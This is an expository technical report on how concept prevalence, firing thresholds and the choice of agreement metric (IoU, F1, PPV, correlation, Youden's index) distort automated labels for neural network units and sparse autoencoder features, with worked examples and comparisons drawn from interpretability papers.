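# How concept prevalence and metric choice distort automated feature labels

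## How a unit gets its label

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A common method is to take a small part of the network, called a unit, observe which inputs make it active, and give it a short description, called a label, such as "dog" or "legal clauses". A large network has far more units than people could inspect one at a time, so researchers have automated the labeling.

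Labeling a unit with a concept means claiming that the inputs that activate the unit match the inputs that contain the concept. How good the match looks depends partly on the unit, but also on which inputs were compared, how someone decided whether the concept was present, and which formula was used to score the match.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in a network that gives a single number for each input. The simplest example is a neuron. In a language model, a neuron has one activation per token (a word or part of a word). In an image network, it often has a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. A weighted sum of neuron activations, or a direction in activation space, is also a unit.

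Neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. A one-phrase label for a polysemantic neuron can be accurate for some of the inputs that activate it and wrong for the rest.

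Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to express one layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list, where each feature is a unit. For an activation vector x, feature i has the value fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's learned direction by fᵢ(x) and adding the results. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one input.

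In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million, but in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Features in the largest therefore fired, on average, on fewer than one token in 100,000. That average includes the roughly 65% of its features that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

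Features are not reliably clean either. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, gave a language model a feature's label and asked it to rank three examples by how strongly the feature fired on them. The model put all three in the right order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% for the others. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

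### Searching a fixed list of concepts

The older way of labelling is an explicit search:

1. Run the probe data through the network.
2. Record the unit's activation on each input.
3. Set a threshold and count the unit as active wherever its activation reaches it.
4. For each candidate concept, mark the inputs that contain it.
5. Score how well the concept's marks agree with the unit's activity.
6. Keep the concept with the highest score.

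Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the same procedure as a maximisation:

ĉ = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the unit, C is the list of candidate concepts, D is the probe data and sim is the agreement metric. The label ĉ is the concept in C that agrees best with f on D, as measured by sim. Changing the concept list, the probe data or the metric can therefore change the unit's label.

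Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this search standard for image networks with *Network Dissection*. They merged five image collections into one probe dataset, Broden, with marks for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most marks covered individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures covered the whole image. For each unit, they chose the threshold that its activation exceeded at 0.5% of all image locations, which fixed the firing rate in advance at φ = 0.005. They then enlarged the unit's coarse activation grid to the size of the image and compared the active region with the marked region for each of 1,197 concepts.

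Their score was intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by their combined area. A unit counted as a detector if its best concept scored above 0.04. This threshold is low, since the shared area need only exceed 4% of the combined area, but the ranking of networks by number of detectors stayed stable when they changed it.

Because the list is fixed, a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly or get the nearest substitute as its label, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged. In one network, the search returned "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines. The problem was worst in early layers, where units tend to detect simple patterns for which the list had few words. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with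 82% and 91% of labels written by people. The concepts on the list also differed greatly in how common they were, with an average of 59,250 image samples per colour and 38 per scene.

### Letting a language model write the label

Most current work on language models drops the fixed list. One model, the explainer, reads examples that activate the unit and writes a free-form description. A second model, the scorer, tests the description on other examples. The approach dates to 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL.

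According to Zhang and Wang, GPT-4 received the five 64-token text excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a description of the neuron. Then, using only that description, it predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other text. The score, now usually called the simulation score, is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly.

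Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 examples, each 32 tokens long, in which the feature was active. One feature was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. In their detection test, the scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. In their fuzzing test, it sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places. Both tests are based on the reasoning that a sparse feature is zero almost everywhere, so predicting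 its activations mostly means predicting whether it is active at all. Zhang and Wang say that simulation scoring and this system, which the research group EleutherAI released as Delphi, dominate current practice.

The two approaches have the same underlying structure. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published evaluations compare two columns of numbers, one holding the unit's activation on each input and the other holding the degree to which the concept is present. Human annotations fill the second column in Network Dissection, and the scorer's predictions fill it in simulation. The approaches differ in how they select among candidate concepts. With a fixed list, every candidate is scored and the label is chosen by score. An explainer usually proposes a single description based only on active examples, so most of the selection happens before scoring.

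Automated scores also contain considerable noise and some artefacts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied parts of the pipeline one at a time on a small language model. The random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on the public site Neuronpedia and found that inactive examples had more marked tokens than active ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples) of 0.969. The language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. A high score on those runs is therefore weak evidence for a label, though Chen did not find that the published rankings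 of features were wrong.

### The four-cell table

Once each input is classified by whether the unit is active and whether the concept is present, it falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | a | b |
| Unit inactive | c | d |

The letters are counts and N is their sum. Prevalence is π = (a + c)/N, and the firing rate is φ = (a + b)/N.

Medical researchers have used this table for decades to evaluate diagnostic tests. The unit corresponds to the test, the concept to the disease, and an active unit to a positive result. Cell b counts the false positives, and cell c counts the missed cases.

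The parallel with medical testing is imperfect. Medical tests are compared on how well they detect a fixed disease, so the column totals stay the same from one test to the next. In labelling, candidate concepts are compared on how well they describe a fixed unit, so the row totals stay the same, but the column totals change because each concept has its own prevalence. The usual conclusion from a "false positive", where the unit fires on an input without the concept, is also that the label is wrong, and there may be nothing wrong with the unit.

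The common agreement metrics are different ways of combining the four counts.

| Metric | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | Share of inputs with the concept on which the unit is active |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | Share of inputs without the concept on which the unit is inactive |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | a / (a + b) | Share of active inputs that contain the concept |
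| Accuracy | (a + d) / N | Share of inputs on which unit and concept agree |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV |
| IoU | a / (a + b + c) | Of the inputs with activity or concept, the share with both |
| Correlation | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables |

F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Unlike accuracy, neither uses d, the number of inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. For a rare concept, d includes nearly all inputs.

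Correlation does not need a threshold. For raw activations xᵢ and concept marks cᵢ, it is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]. This reduces to the formula in the table when both variables are 0 or 1.

Two other metrics use every possible threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold falls. The area under this curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity over the same thresholds, and the area under it (AUPRC) is in effect the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity.

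### Names that change sides

In machine learning, two of these quantities are called precision and recall. Both terms require treating one column as the truth and the other as a prediction, and papers on unit labels differ on which column is the truth.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the unit's activity, which they treat as the truth. Their "recall" is therefore the share of active inputs that contain the concept, which is PPV, and their "precision" is sensitivity. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Yan and colleagues, the same three authors in a different order, treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, so their "recall" is sensitivity and their "precision" is PPV. They also cite an earlier paper by Bolei Zhou and colleagues as using precision in one section and recall in another.

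| Quantity | Oikarinen and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P(active given concept), sensitivity | Precision | Recall |
| P(concept given active), PPV | Recall | Precision |
| ROC AUC, concept as the truth | Inverse AUC | AUROC |
| ROC AUC, unit activity as the truth | AUC | Not used |

The difference between the last two rows is easier to miss. Both areas are legitimate, but a finding about one does not carry over to the other. AUPRC also has these two versions, and the previous section defines both kinds of area with the concept as the truth. Balanced accuracy has two versions as well. The one that takes the concept as the truth is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse balanced accuracy". Swapping b and c does not change plain accuracy, F1, IoU or correlation, so each has only one version.

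The meaning of "specificity" has also changed. Templeton and colleagues use it for how reliably the concept is present when a feature is active, which is again PPV. They found sensitivity harder to measure. This is probably because PPV needs concept marks only for the inputs on which the unit fired, the top row of the table, while sensitivity requires finding the concept wherever it occurs.

### Six images and four labels

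In a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the metrics lead to different labels for the same unit. The probe data are six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three and inactive on the rest, so it detects pets perfectly. The candidate labels are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal".

For "dog", the unit is active on both dog images (a = 2) and on one image without a dog, the cat image (b = 1). It misses no dog (c = 0) and stays inactive on the three remaining images (d = 3). Sensitivity is 2/2, PPV is 2/3 and IoU is 2/3. Oikarinen and colleagues give those three scores for each label, and the other columns follow from the same counts.

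| Label | a, b, c, d | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Accuracy | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0.50 | undefined | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

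Sensitivity gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score, so it cannot rule out a label that is too narrow. PPV cannot rule out one that is too broad, because it scores "pet" and "animal" equally. IoU, F1 and accuracy all score "pet" highest, with no ties. Specificity and correlation are undefined for "animal", because every image contains one and both formulas divide by zero, so a pipeline that uses them needs a rule for such concepts.

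IoU picks the right label in this example only because "pet" is one of the candidates. Without "pet", IoU would choose "dog" and PPV would choose "animal" for the same unit and the same six images. "Dog" would have twice the IoU of "cat", even though the unit fires on every dog and every cat, because the probe data contain two dogs and one cat.

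## What prevalence does to each score

Most agreement metrics depend on how common the concept is, so a unit that behaves identically on two probe datasets can get very different scores for the same label. Prevalence varies widely between real datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared two image collections from Broden. Dogs had a prevalence of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k.

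The effect is easiest to see when the unit's sensitivity and specificity stay constant and only the prevalence π changes. This is rarely possible with real probe sets, since the examples of a concept usually change along with their number, but the calculation shows how much of a score comes from prevalence alone.

### The metrics as functions of prevalence

Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A share π of all inputs contains the concept, and the unit fires on a share Se of those, so cell a of the four-cell table holds Se·π of the inputs. The other cells follow in the same way:

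a = Se·π, b = (1 − Sp)(1 − π), c = (1 − Se)·π, d = Sp·(1 − π)

Putting these shares into the formulas for the metrics gives:

| Quantity | In terms of Se, Sp and π |
|---|---|
| Firing rate φ | Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π) |
| PPV | Se·π / φ |
| Accuracy | Se·π + Sp·(1 − π) |
| F1 | 2·Se·π / (π + φ) |
| IoU | Se·π / [π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)] |
| Correlation | (Se + Sp − 1) · √[π(1 − π) / (φ(1 − φ))] |
| Se + Sp − 1 | Se + Sp − 1 |

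Only the last row, Se + Sp − 1, has no π in it, so it does not depend on prevalence. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this property prevalence invariance. Medical researchers call the score Youden's index. It is the unit's firing rate on inputs with the concept minus its firing rate on inputs without it, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a unit that fires equally often on both. The average of sensitivity and specificity is also prevalence invariant, because it is Youden's index on a different scale. The average of PPV and its counterpart for inactive inputs does depend on prevalence.

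The ROC curve also stays the same when prevalence changes, since each point on it consists of a sensitivity and a false positive rate, but the precision-recall curve moves. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives PPV at a fixed sensitivity as a function of the ratio of positive to negative cases, and notes that average precision scores for different kinds of visual object therefore depend on each object's ratio. A concept with an AUPRC of 0.6 may score higher than one with an AUPRC of 0.3 only because it is more common.

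### One unit at three prevalences

A unit with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 fires on 80% of inputs that contain the concept and 1% of those that do not. The counts below are for such a unit on 100,000 inputs.

| | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 | π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, concept present (a) | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| Active, concept absent (b) | 900 | 990 | 999 |
| Inactive, concept present (c) | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
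| Firing rate φ | 0.089 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| IoU | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Se + Sp − 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

As the concept becomes rarer, correct firings drop in proportion, while false firings hardly change because nearly all inputs lack the concept anyway. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) gives the general rule: the ratio of false to true positives scales with (1 − π)/π. Here it rises from 0.11 to 12.5, a factor of 111. The same ratio appears in F1 when *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, rewrites it as

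F1 = 2·Se / [2·Se + ((1 − π)/π)·(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

Expressed as the odds that an active input contains the concept, PPV is π/(1 − π) multiplied by Se/(1 − Sp). For this unit, Se/(1 − Sp) is 80, so an input with the concept is 80 times as likely to activate the unit as an input without it. PPV still falls below one half once the concept is rarer than 1 in 81. A unit that tracks its concept closely can therefore have a PPV of 0.07.

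Most of the distortion in F1 happens at low prevalence. Between π = 0.1 and π = 1, this unit's F1 changes only from 0.85 to 0.89. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives, for any test, a threshold prevalence above which F1 can vary by a factor of at most 1.5. Below the threshold, the factor has no limit. Concepts in language data are often rare enough to fall well below this threshold.

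Correlation also falls, although it uses all four cells. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves that when d is very large compared with the other cells, correlation approaches the square root of sensitivity times PPV. For the unit in the table at π = 0.001, this approximation gives 0.244, and the exact value is 0.242. Including d in the formula therefore does little to stop correlation from falling when the concept is rare.

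Accuracy, by contrast, equals Sp − (Sp − Se)·π, so it rises towards 0.99 as the concept becomes rarer. A unit that never fires would score even higher, with an accuracy of 0.999 at π = 0.001.

For a rare concept, a small change in specificity also matters much more than a large change in sensitivity. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) compared two tests for latent tuberculosis in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*. They assumed that, in every country, the first test had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and the second had 88% and 86%. Switching from the first test to the second in the United States, where they put prevalence at 4.7%, would add 37.7 false positives for each extra infection found. In the Ivory Coast, where they put prevalence at 54.6%, it would add 1.5 for each extra infection.

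The same arithmetic applies to units. At π = 0.001, raising the example unit's sensitivity from 0.8 to 1.0 increases its IoU from 0.07 to 0.09, while raising its specificity from 0.99 to 0.999 instead increases its IoU to 0.40. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) graphs this trade-off. The combinations of sensitivity and false positive rate that give the same F1 lie on a straight line whose slope depends on prevalence. To keep F1 at 0.5 when the false positive rate rises by one percentage point, sensitivity must rise by 3 points at π = 0.1 and by 33 points at π = 0.01.

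### F1 and IoU always give the same ranking

The formula F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) explains why F1 and IoU can never disagree about which of two labels is better, although they differ in every column of the table. It follows from dividing the top and bottom of F1 by a + b + c, as Oikarinen and colleagues show in an appendix. For two labels with IoU scores J₁ and J₂, the difference in F1 is then

2J₁/(1 + J₁) − 2J₂/(1 + J₂) = 2(J₁ − J₂) / [(1 + J₁)(1 + J₂)]

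F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises as IoU rises, so the label with the higher IoU also has the higher F1. This holds at any prevalence, within and across units and datasets. IoU cut-offs also convert exactly to F1 cut-offs, so Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 cut-off of about 0.077.

When scores are averaged over units, IoU and F1 can rank labelling methods differently, so a paper that compares methods by average score may reach opposite conclusions with the two metrics. Suppose one method gets an IoU of 0.5 on both of two units, and another gets 1.0 and 0.05. The second method has the higher mean IoU, 0.525 against 0.5, but the lower mean F1, 0.55 against 0.67.

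### What an unrelated concept scores by chance

A low IoU is only informative next to the score that a concept with no connection to the unit would get. If the two are independent, both are present on a share πφ of inputs, and at least one is present on a share π + φ − πφ. The chance level is therefore

IoU = πφ / (π + φ − πφ)

Ecologists use the same score, which they call the Jaccard coefficient, to measure how often two species occur at the same sites. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that this formula gives the exact expected value for a sample of any size, if samples in which neither species occurs are assigned that same value by convention.

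Turning the formula upside down makes its behaviour clearer: 1/IoU = 1/π + 1/φ − 1. The chance level rises with π and with φ, and it always stays below the smaller of the two. For a unit that counts as active on its top 5% of inputs (φ = 0.05), the values are:

| Prevalence π | Chance IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 |

At this firing rate, an IoU of 0.04 is about 40 times the chance level for a concept present in one input per thousand, but below chance for a concept present in half of them. Any concept present in more than a sixth of inputs would, on average, pass a cut-off of 0.04 even if it were unrelated to the unit.

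PPV has a simpler chance level, π. If half the inputs contain people, half of any unrelated unit's active inputs will too. Correlation and Youden's index are both zero under independence, so their chance levels don't depend on prevalence.

### Ceilings from mismatched rates

Scores also have an upper limit when the unit and the concept occur at different rates. Let m be the smaller of π and φ, and M the larger. The overlap, a, cannot be larger than m, and the combined area cannot be smaller than M, so IoU cannot exceed m/M.

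Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate how to turn a unit's activations into yes-or-no values by counting the top 5% as yes. In the image dataset ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of the images. With that threshold, a unit that fires on every image of one class can score at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, because 49 out of every 50 firings must be on images of other classes.

The same reasoning gives a chance level and a ceiling for each metric once π and φ are known.

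| Metric | Value if unrelated | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | φ | the smaller of 1 and φ/π |
| PPV | π | the smaller of 1 and π/φ |
| Accuracy | πφ + (1 − π)(1 − φ) | 1 − (M − m) |
| F1 | 2πφ / (π + φ) | 2m / (m + M) |
| IoU | πφ / (π + φ − πφ) | m / M |
| Correlation | 0 | √[m(1 − M) / (M(1 − m))] |

*Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) shows that two yes-or-no variables can reach a correlation of 1 only if they have the same rate. This cap may surprise people, who usually read correlation on a fixed scale from −1 to 1. One of the paper's examples uses records of cars overtaking a cyclist, who wore a helmet in 48.8% of cases. The car passed less than a metre away in 4.7% of cases. Even if the cyclist had worn a helmet during every close pass, the correlation would have been only 0.23. For the ImageNet class and the top-5% unit, the cap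 is 0.14.

The correlation's lower limit also depends on prevalence. A unit with φ = 0.05 that never fires on a concept with π = 0.001 has a correlation of −0.007, almost indistinguishable from no relationship. *Rarity of microbial species* (Cougoul, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in the search for microbes that exclude each other, since two rare species seldom occur together even when neither excludes the other. Using raw activations removes the threshold, but the limits of Pearson correlation still depend on how the values are distributed.

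*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from these caps that correlation is not particularly useful for yes-or-no variables, which is too strong a conclusion for labelling. If a unit really fires on 5% of inputs, a concept found in 0.1% of them accounts for at most one firing in fifty, so it should score low as a description of the unit. The cap becomes misleading when researchers read the score as a measure of how well the unit detects the concept, or when they compute φ using a threshold chosen for convenience. In the second case, a low score may reflect the threshold more than the label.

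### Which concepts can pass Network Dissection's cut-off

Network Dissection's fixed firing rate of 0.005 and IoU cut-off of 0.04 determine which concepts can be used as labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the original paper, keeps both values. At that firing rate, m/M is above 0.04 only if the concept covers more than 0.02% and less than 12.5% of the pixels. Outside this range, no unit can count as a detector for the concept, however well it responds to it.

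Inside the range, the same IoU cut-off requires very different PPVs and sensitivities for different concepts. An IoU of 0.04 requires a PPV of (1 + π/φ)/26, which in turn determines the required sensitivity.

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | PPV needed for 0.04 | Sensitivity needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
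| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A concept that covers 0.5% of pixels can become a unit's label when it appears in only 8% of the unit's active area, but a concept that covers 10% of pixels must appear in 81% of that area. Colours are the clearest example of such common concepts. Broden assigns one of eleven colour names to every pixel, so a colour covers 9.1% of the data on average, and a colour with that coverage cannot have an IoU above 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot become a label.

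These limits are approximate for most other categories. Bau and colleagues sum each concept's overlap only over images with at least one label from the same category, such as texture or scene, so both π and φ should be measured on those images. A unit that fires at 0.5% of locations overall may fire much more often on the texture images, for example. Colours avoid this problem because every image has colour labels. Enlarging the activation grid to the size of the image can also change the active area slightly.

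*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network with the most detectors. The chance level partly answers this criticism. At φ = 0.005, an unrelated concept has an expected IoU below 0.005 whatever its prevalence, so 0.04 is at least eight times chance. However, the search keeps the best of more than a thousand concepts, and the best of many chance scores will be higher than the average. The cut-off also remains low as a test of meaning, since a label that fits 8% of a unit's active area describes that unit poorly.

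Clear detectors score well above the cut-off. The ResNet units on Bau and colleagues' project page have IoU scores from 0.087 to 0.293. If the firing rate φ is 0.005 on the relevant images, a concept must cover between about 0.15% and 1.7% of the pixels for a score of 0.293 to be possible. The best examples therefore come from a narrow range of prevalences around the firing rate.

### How the threshold chooses the firing rate

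For a unit with graded activations, φ depends on where the researcher puts the threshold. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to Labradors, less strongly to other dogs, less again to other animals, and hardly at all to anything else. Labradors appear in 0.1% of the images, dogs in 1% and animals in 10%. The IoU of each label then depends entirely on the threshold:

| Inputs counted as active | Labrador | Dog | Animal |
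|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Top 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Each threshold gives a perfect score to the concept whose prevalence equals it. The label changes from one concept to the next at the geometric mean of their prevalences, which is about 0.32% for "Labrador" and "dog". Each of the three labels describes only the part of the unit's range above one threshold, though none is wrong.

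When a concept becomes more common in the probe data, a unit's IoU rises under a fixed threshold but can fall under a fixed quantile. The unit with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 has a fixed threshold, so it fires more often as the concept becomes more common. If it were a dog detector, its IoU would be 0.27 at ADE20k's dog prevalence and 0.75 at Pascal's. A rule that always marks the top 0.5% as active keeps φ constant, so the threshold has to rise and sensitivity falls. A unit that ranks every dog above everything else could then reach an IoU of 1.0 at a prevalence of 0.5%, but no more than 0.042 at 12%.

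This may explain some of the changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues saw when they ran Network Dissection on the same network with each collection. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other, as would happen if the concept were too rare or too common there to pass. The researchers suspected differences in data distribution and gave the dog figures as an example. But the collections also contain different scenes, so the result does not isolate the effect of prevalence.

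Oikarinen and colleagues usually chose the quantile by testing which value worked best for each metric on a small set of units with known concepts. Each metric still applies one value to units with very different firing patterns, and they suggest that this is partly why metrics that use raw activations did somewhat better in their comparison. For neurons in a hidden layer, they used Network Dissection's 0.5%. At that setting, a single ImageNet class cannot score above 0.2, but a broader category of five classes can score 1.0.

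Sparse autoencoder features have a natural threshold at zero, because most of their activations are exactly zero. Counting every non-zero activation as active makes φ a property of the feature and the data, but it does not remove the ceiling on IoU. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and a concept appears in one token in 1,000, their IoU cannot exceed 0.01, even if the concept is present every time the feature fires.

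## How the winning label depends on the metric

The winning label is the candidate with the highest score, and candidates usually differ in prevalence. A distortion that seems harmless in a single score can therefore change which label wins. This is most likely for units that respond strongly to one concept and weakly to a related one, because both labels are defensible.

### "Dog" against "animal"

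Suppose a unit fires on 90% of dog images, 30% of images of other animals and 0.1% of everything else. The candidate labels are "dog" and "animal", which includes dogs. Probe set A is 10% dogs and 2% other animals. Probe set B is 0.2% dogs and 10% other animals. The unit fires at the same three rates in both sets.

In set A, dogs that activate the unit make up 9% of all images (0.9 × 0.10), other animals that activate it make up 0.6%, and non-animal images that activate it make up 0.09%. The firing rate φ is the sum of these, 0.0969. For "dog", F1 is 2 × 0.09 / (0.10 + 0.0969) = 0.914. For "animal", it is 2 × 0.096 / (0.12 + 0.0969) = 0.885. The other scores follow the same way.

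| Metric | Set A: dog | Set A: animal | Set B: dog | Set B: animal | Winner in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.104 | 0.472 | dog, animal |
| IoU | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.055 | 0.309 | dog, animal |
| Correlation | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.218 | 0.529 | dog, animal |
| PPV | 0.929 | 0.991 | 0.055 | 0.973 | animal, animal |
| Se + Sp − 1 | 0.892 | 0.799 | 0.869 | 0.311 | dog, dog |
| Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.929 | dog, dog |

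The winning label under F1, IoU and correlation differs between the two sets. The winner under PPV stays the same because PPV can never rank "dog" above "animal". Every dog is an animal, so the unit's active images always include at least as many animals as dogs, whatever the probe data. The same holds for any two labels where one concept contains the other.

Sensitivity plus specificity minus one ranks "dog" first in both sets. With these firing rates, "animal" could rank first only if animals made up more than two-thirds of all images. Accuracy also ranks "dog" first in both sets, but in set B an empty label that marked no images would score 0.967, nearly the same as "dog".

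### What would make either label right

A label stands for a claim about inputs that can be true of one set of inputs and false of another. "When the unit fires, the image shows a dog" is true of 93% of firings in set A and 5.5% in set B. "The unit fires when the image shows an animal" is true of 80% of animals in set A and 31% in set B. The list of three firing rates is correct in both sets, but it is too long to be a label.

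Someone who uses the unit to sort pet photos, with a mix like set A, can read a firing as "dog" and seldom be wrong. On a wildlife camera with a mix like set B, 92% of the same unit's firings come from other animals, so that reading would nearly always be wrong. Choosing between the labels therefore requires specifying the target population, meaning the inputs for which the label is supposed to be true.

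The right metric also depends on the label's purpose. High PPV matters for interpreting a firing, and high sensitivity matters for catching every dog. Even with the purpose fixed, the choice of label can still depend on the dataset, because the PPV of "dog" differs between sets A and B. Researchers who don't name a target population are using the probe data as one by default.

### Testing metrics with spoiled labels

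Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on units with a correct label. They deliberately corrupted the label and checked whether each metric gave the corrupted version a lower score.

The missing-labels test erases each of the concept's marks with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test keeps every mark and adds new ones to randomly chosen inputs until the concept is, on average, twice as common. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

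They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a success whenever a unit's score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if it succeeded on more than 90% of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones. The real units came from eight settings. Six used image networks, with probe images from ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and CUB200 (birds). The other two used output units of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The simulated units matched their concepts perfectly, and the concepts occurred at five frequencies.

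The table gives the percentage of successes, using this report's terms in place of the paper's. Some metrics change when the columns swap roles, so "activity as truth" and "concept as truth" distinguish the two versions.

| Metric | Missing labels: real, simulated | Extra labels: real, simulated | Wrong labels it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99, 100 | 100, 100 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99, 100 | 99, 100 | passes |
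| AUPRC, activity as truth | 96, 100 | 99, 100 | passes |
| F1 | 94, 100 | 100, 100 | passes |
| IoU | 94, 100 | 100, 100 | passes |
| PPV | 99, 100 | 0, 0 | too broad |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 99, 100 | 54, 60 | too broad |
| ROC AUC, activity as truth | 95, 100 | 59, 60 | too broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88, 100 | 60, 44 | mainly too broad |
| Sensitivity | 46, 0 | 100, 100 | too narrow |
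| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 64, 60 | 100, 100 | too narrow |
| ROC AUC, concept as truth | 53, 60 | 100, 100 | too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 60, 60 | 99, 100 | too narrow |
| Accuracy | 24, 60 | 70, 70 | both |
| Spearman correlation | 64, 67 | 49, 44 | both |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80, 100 | 60, 20 | both |
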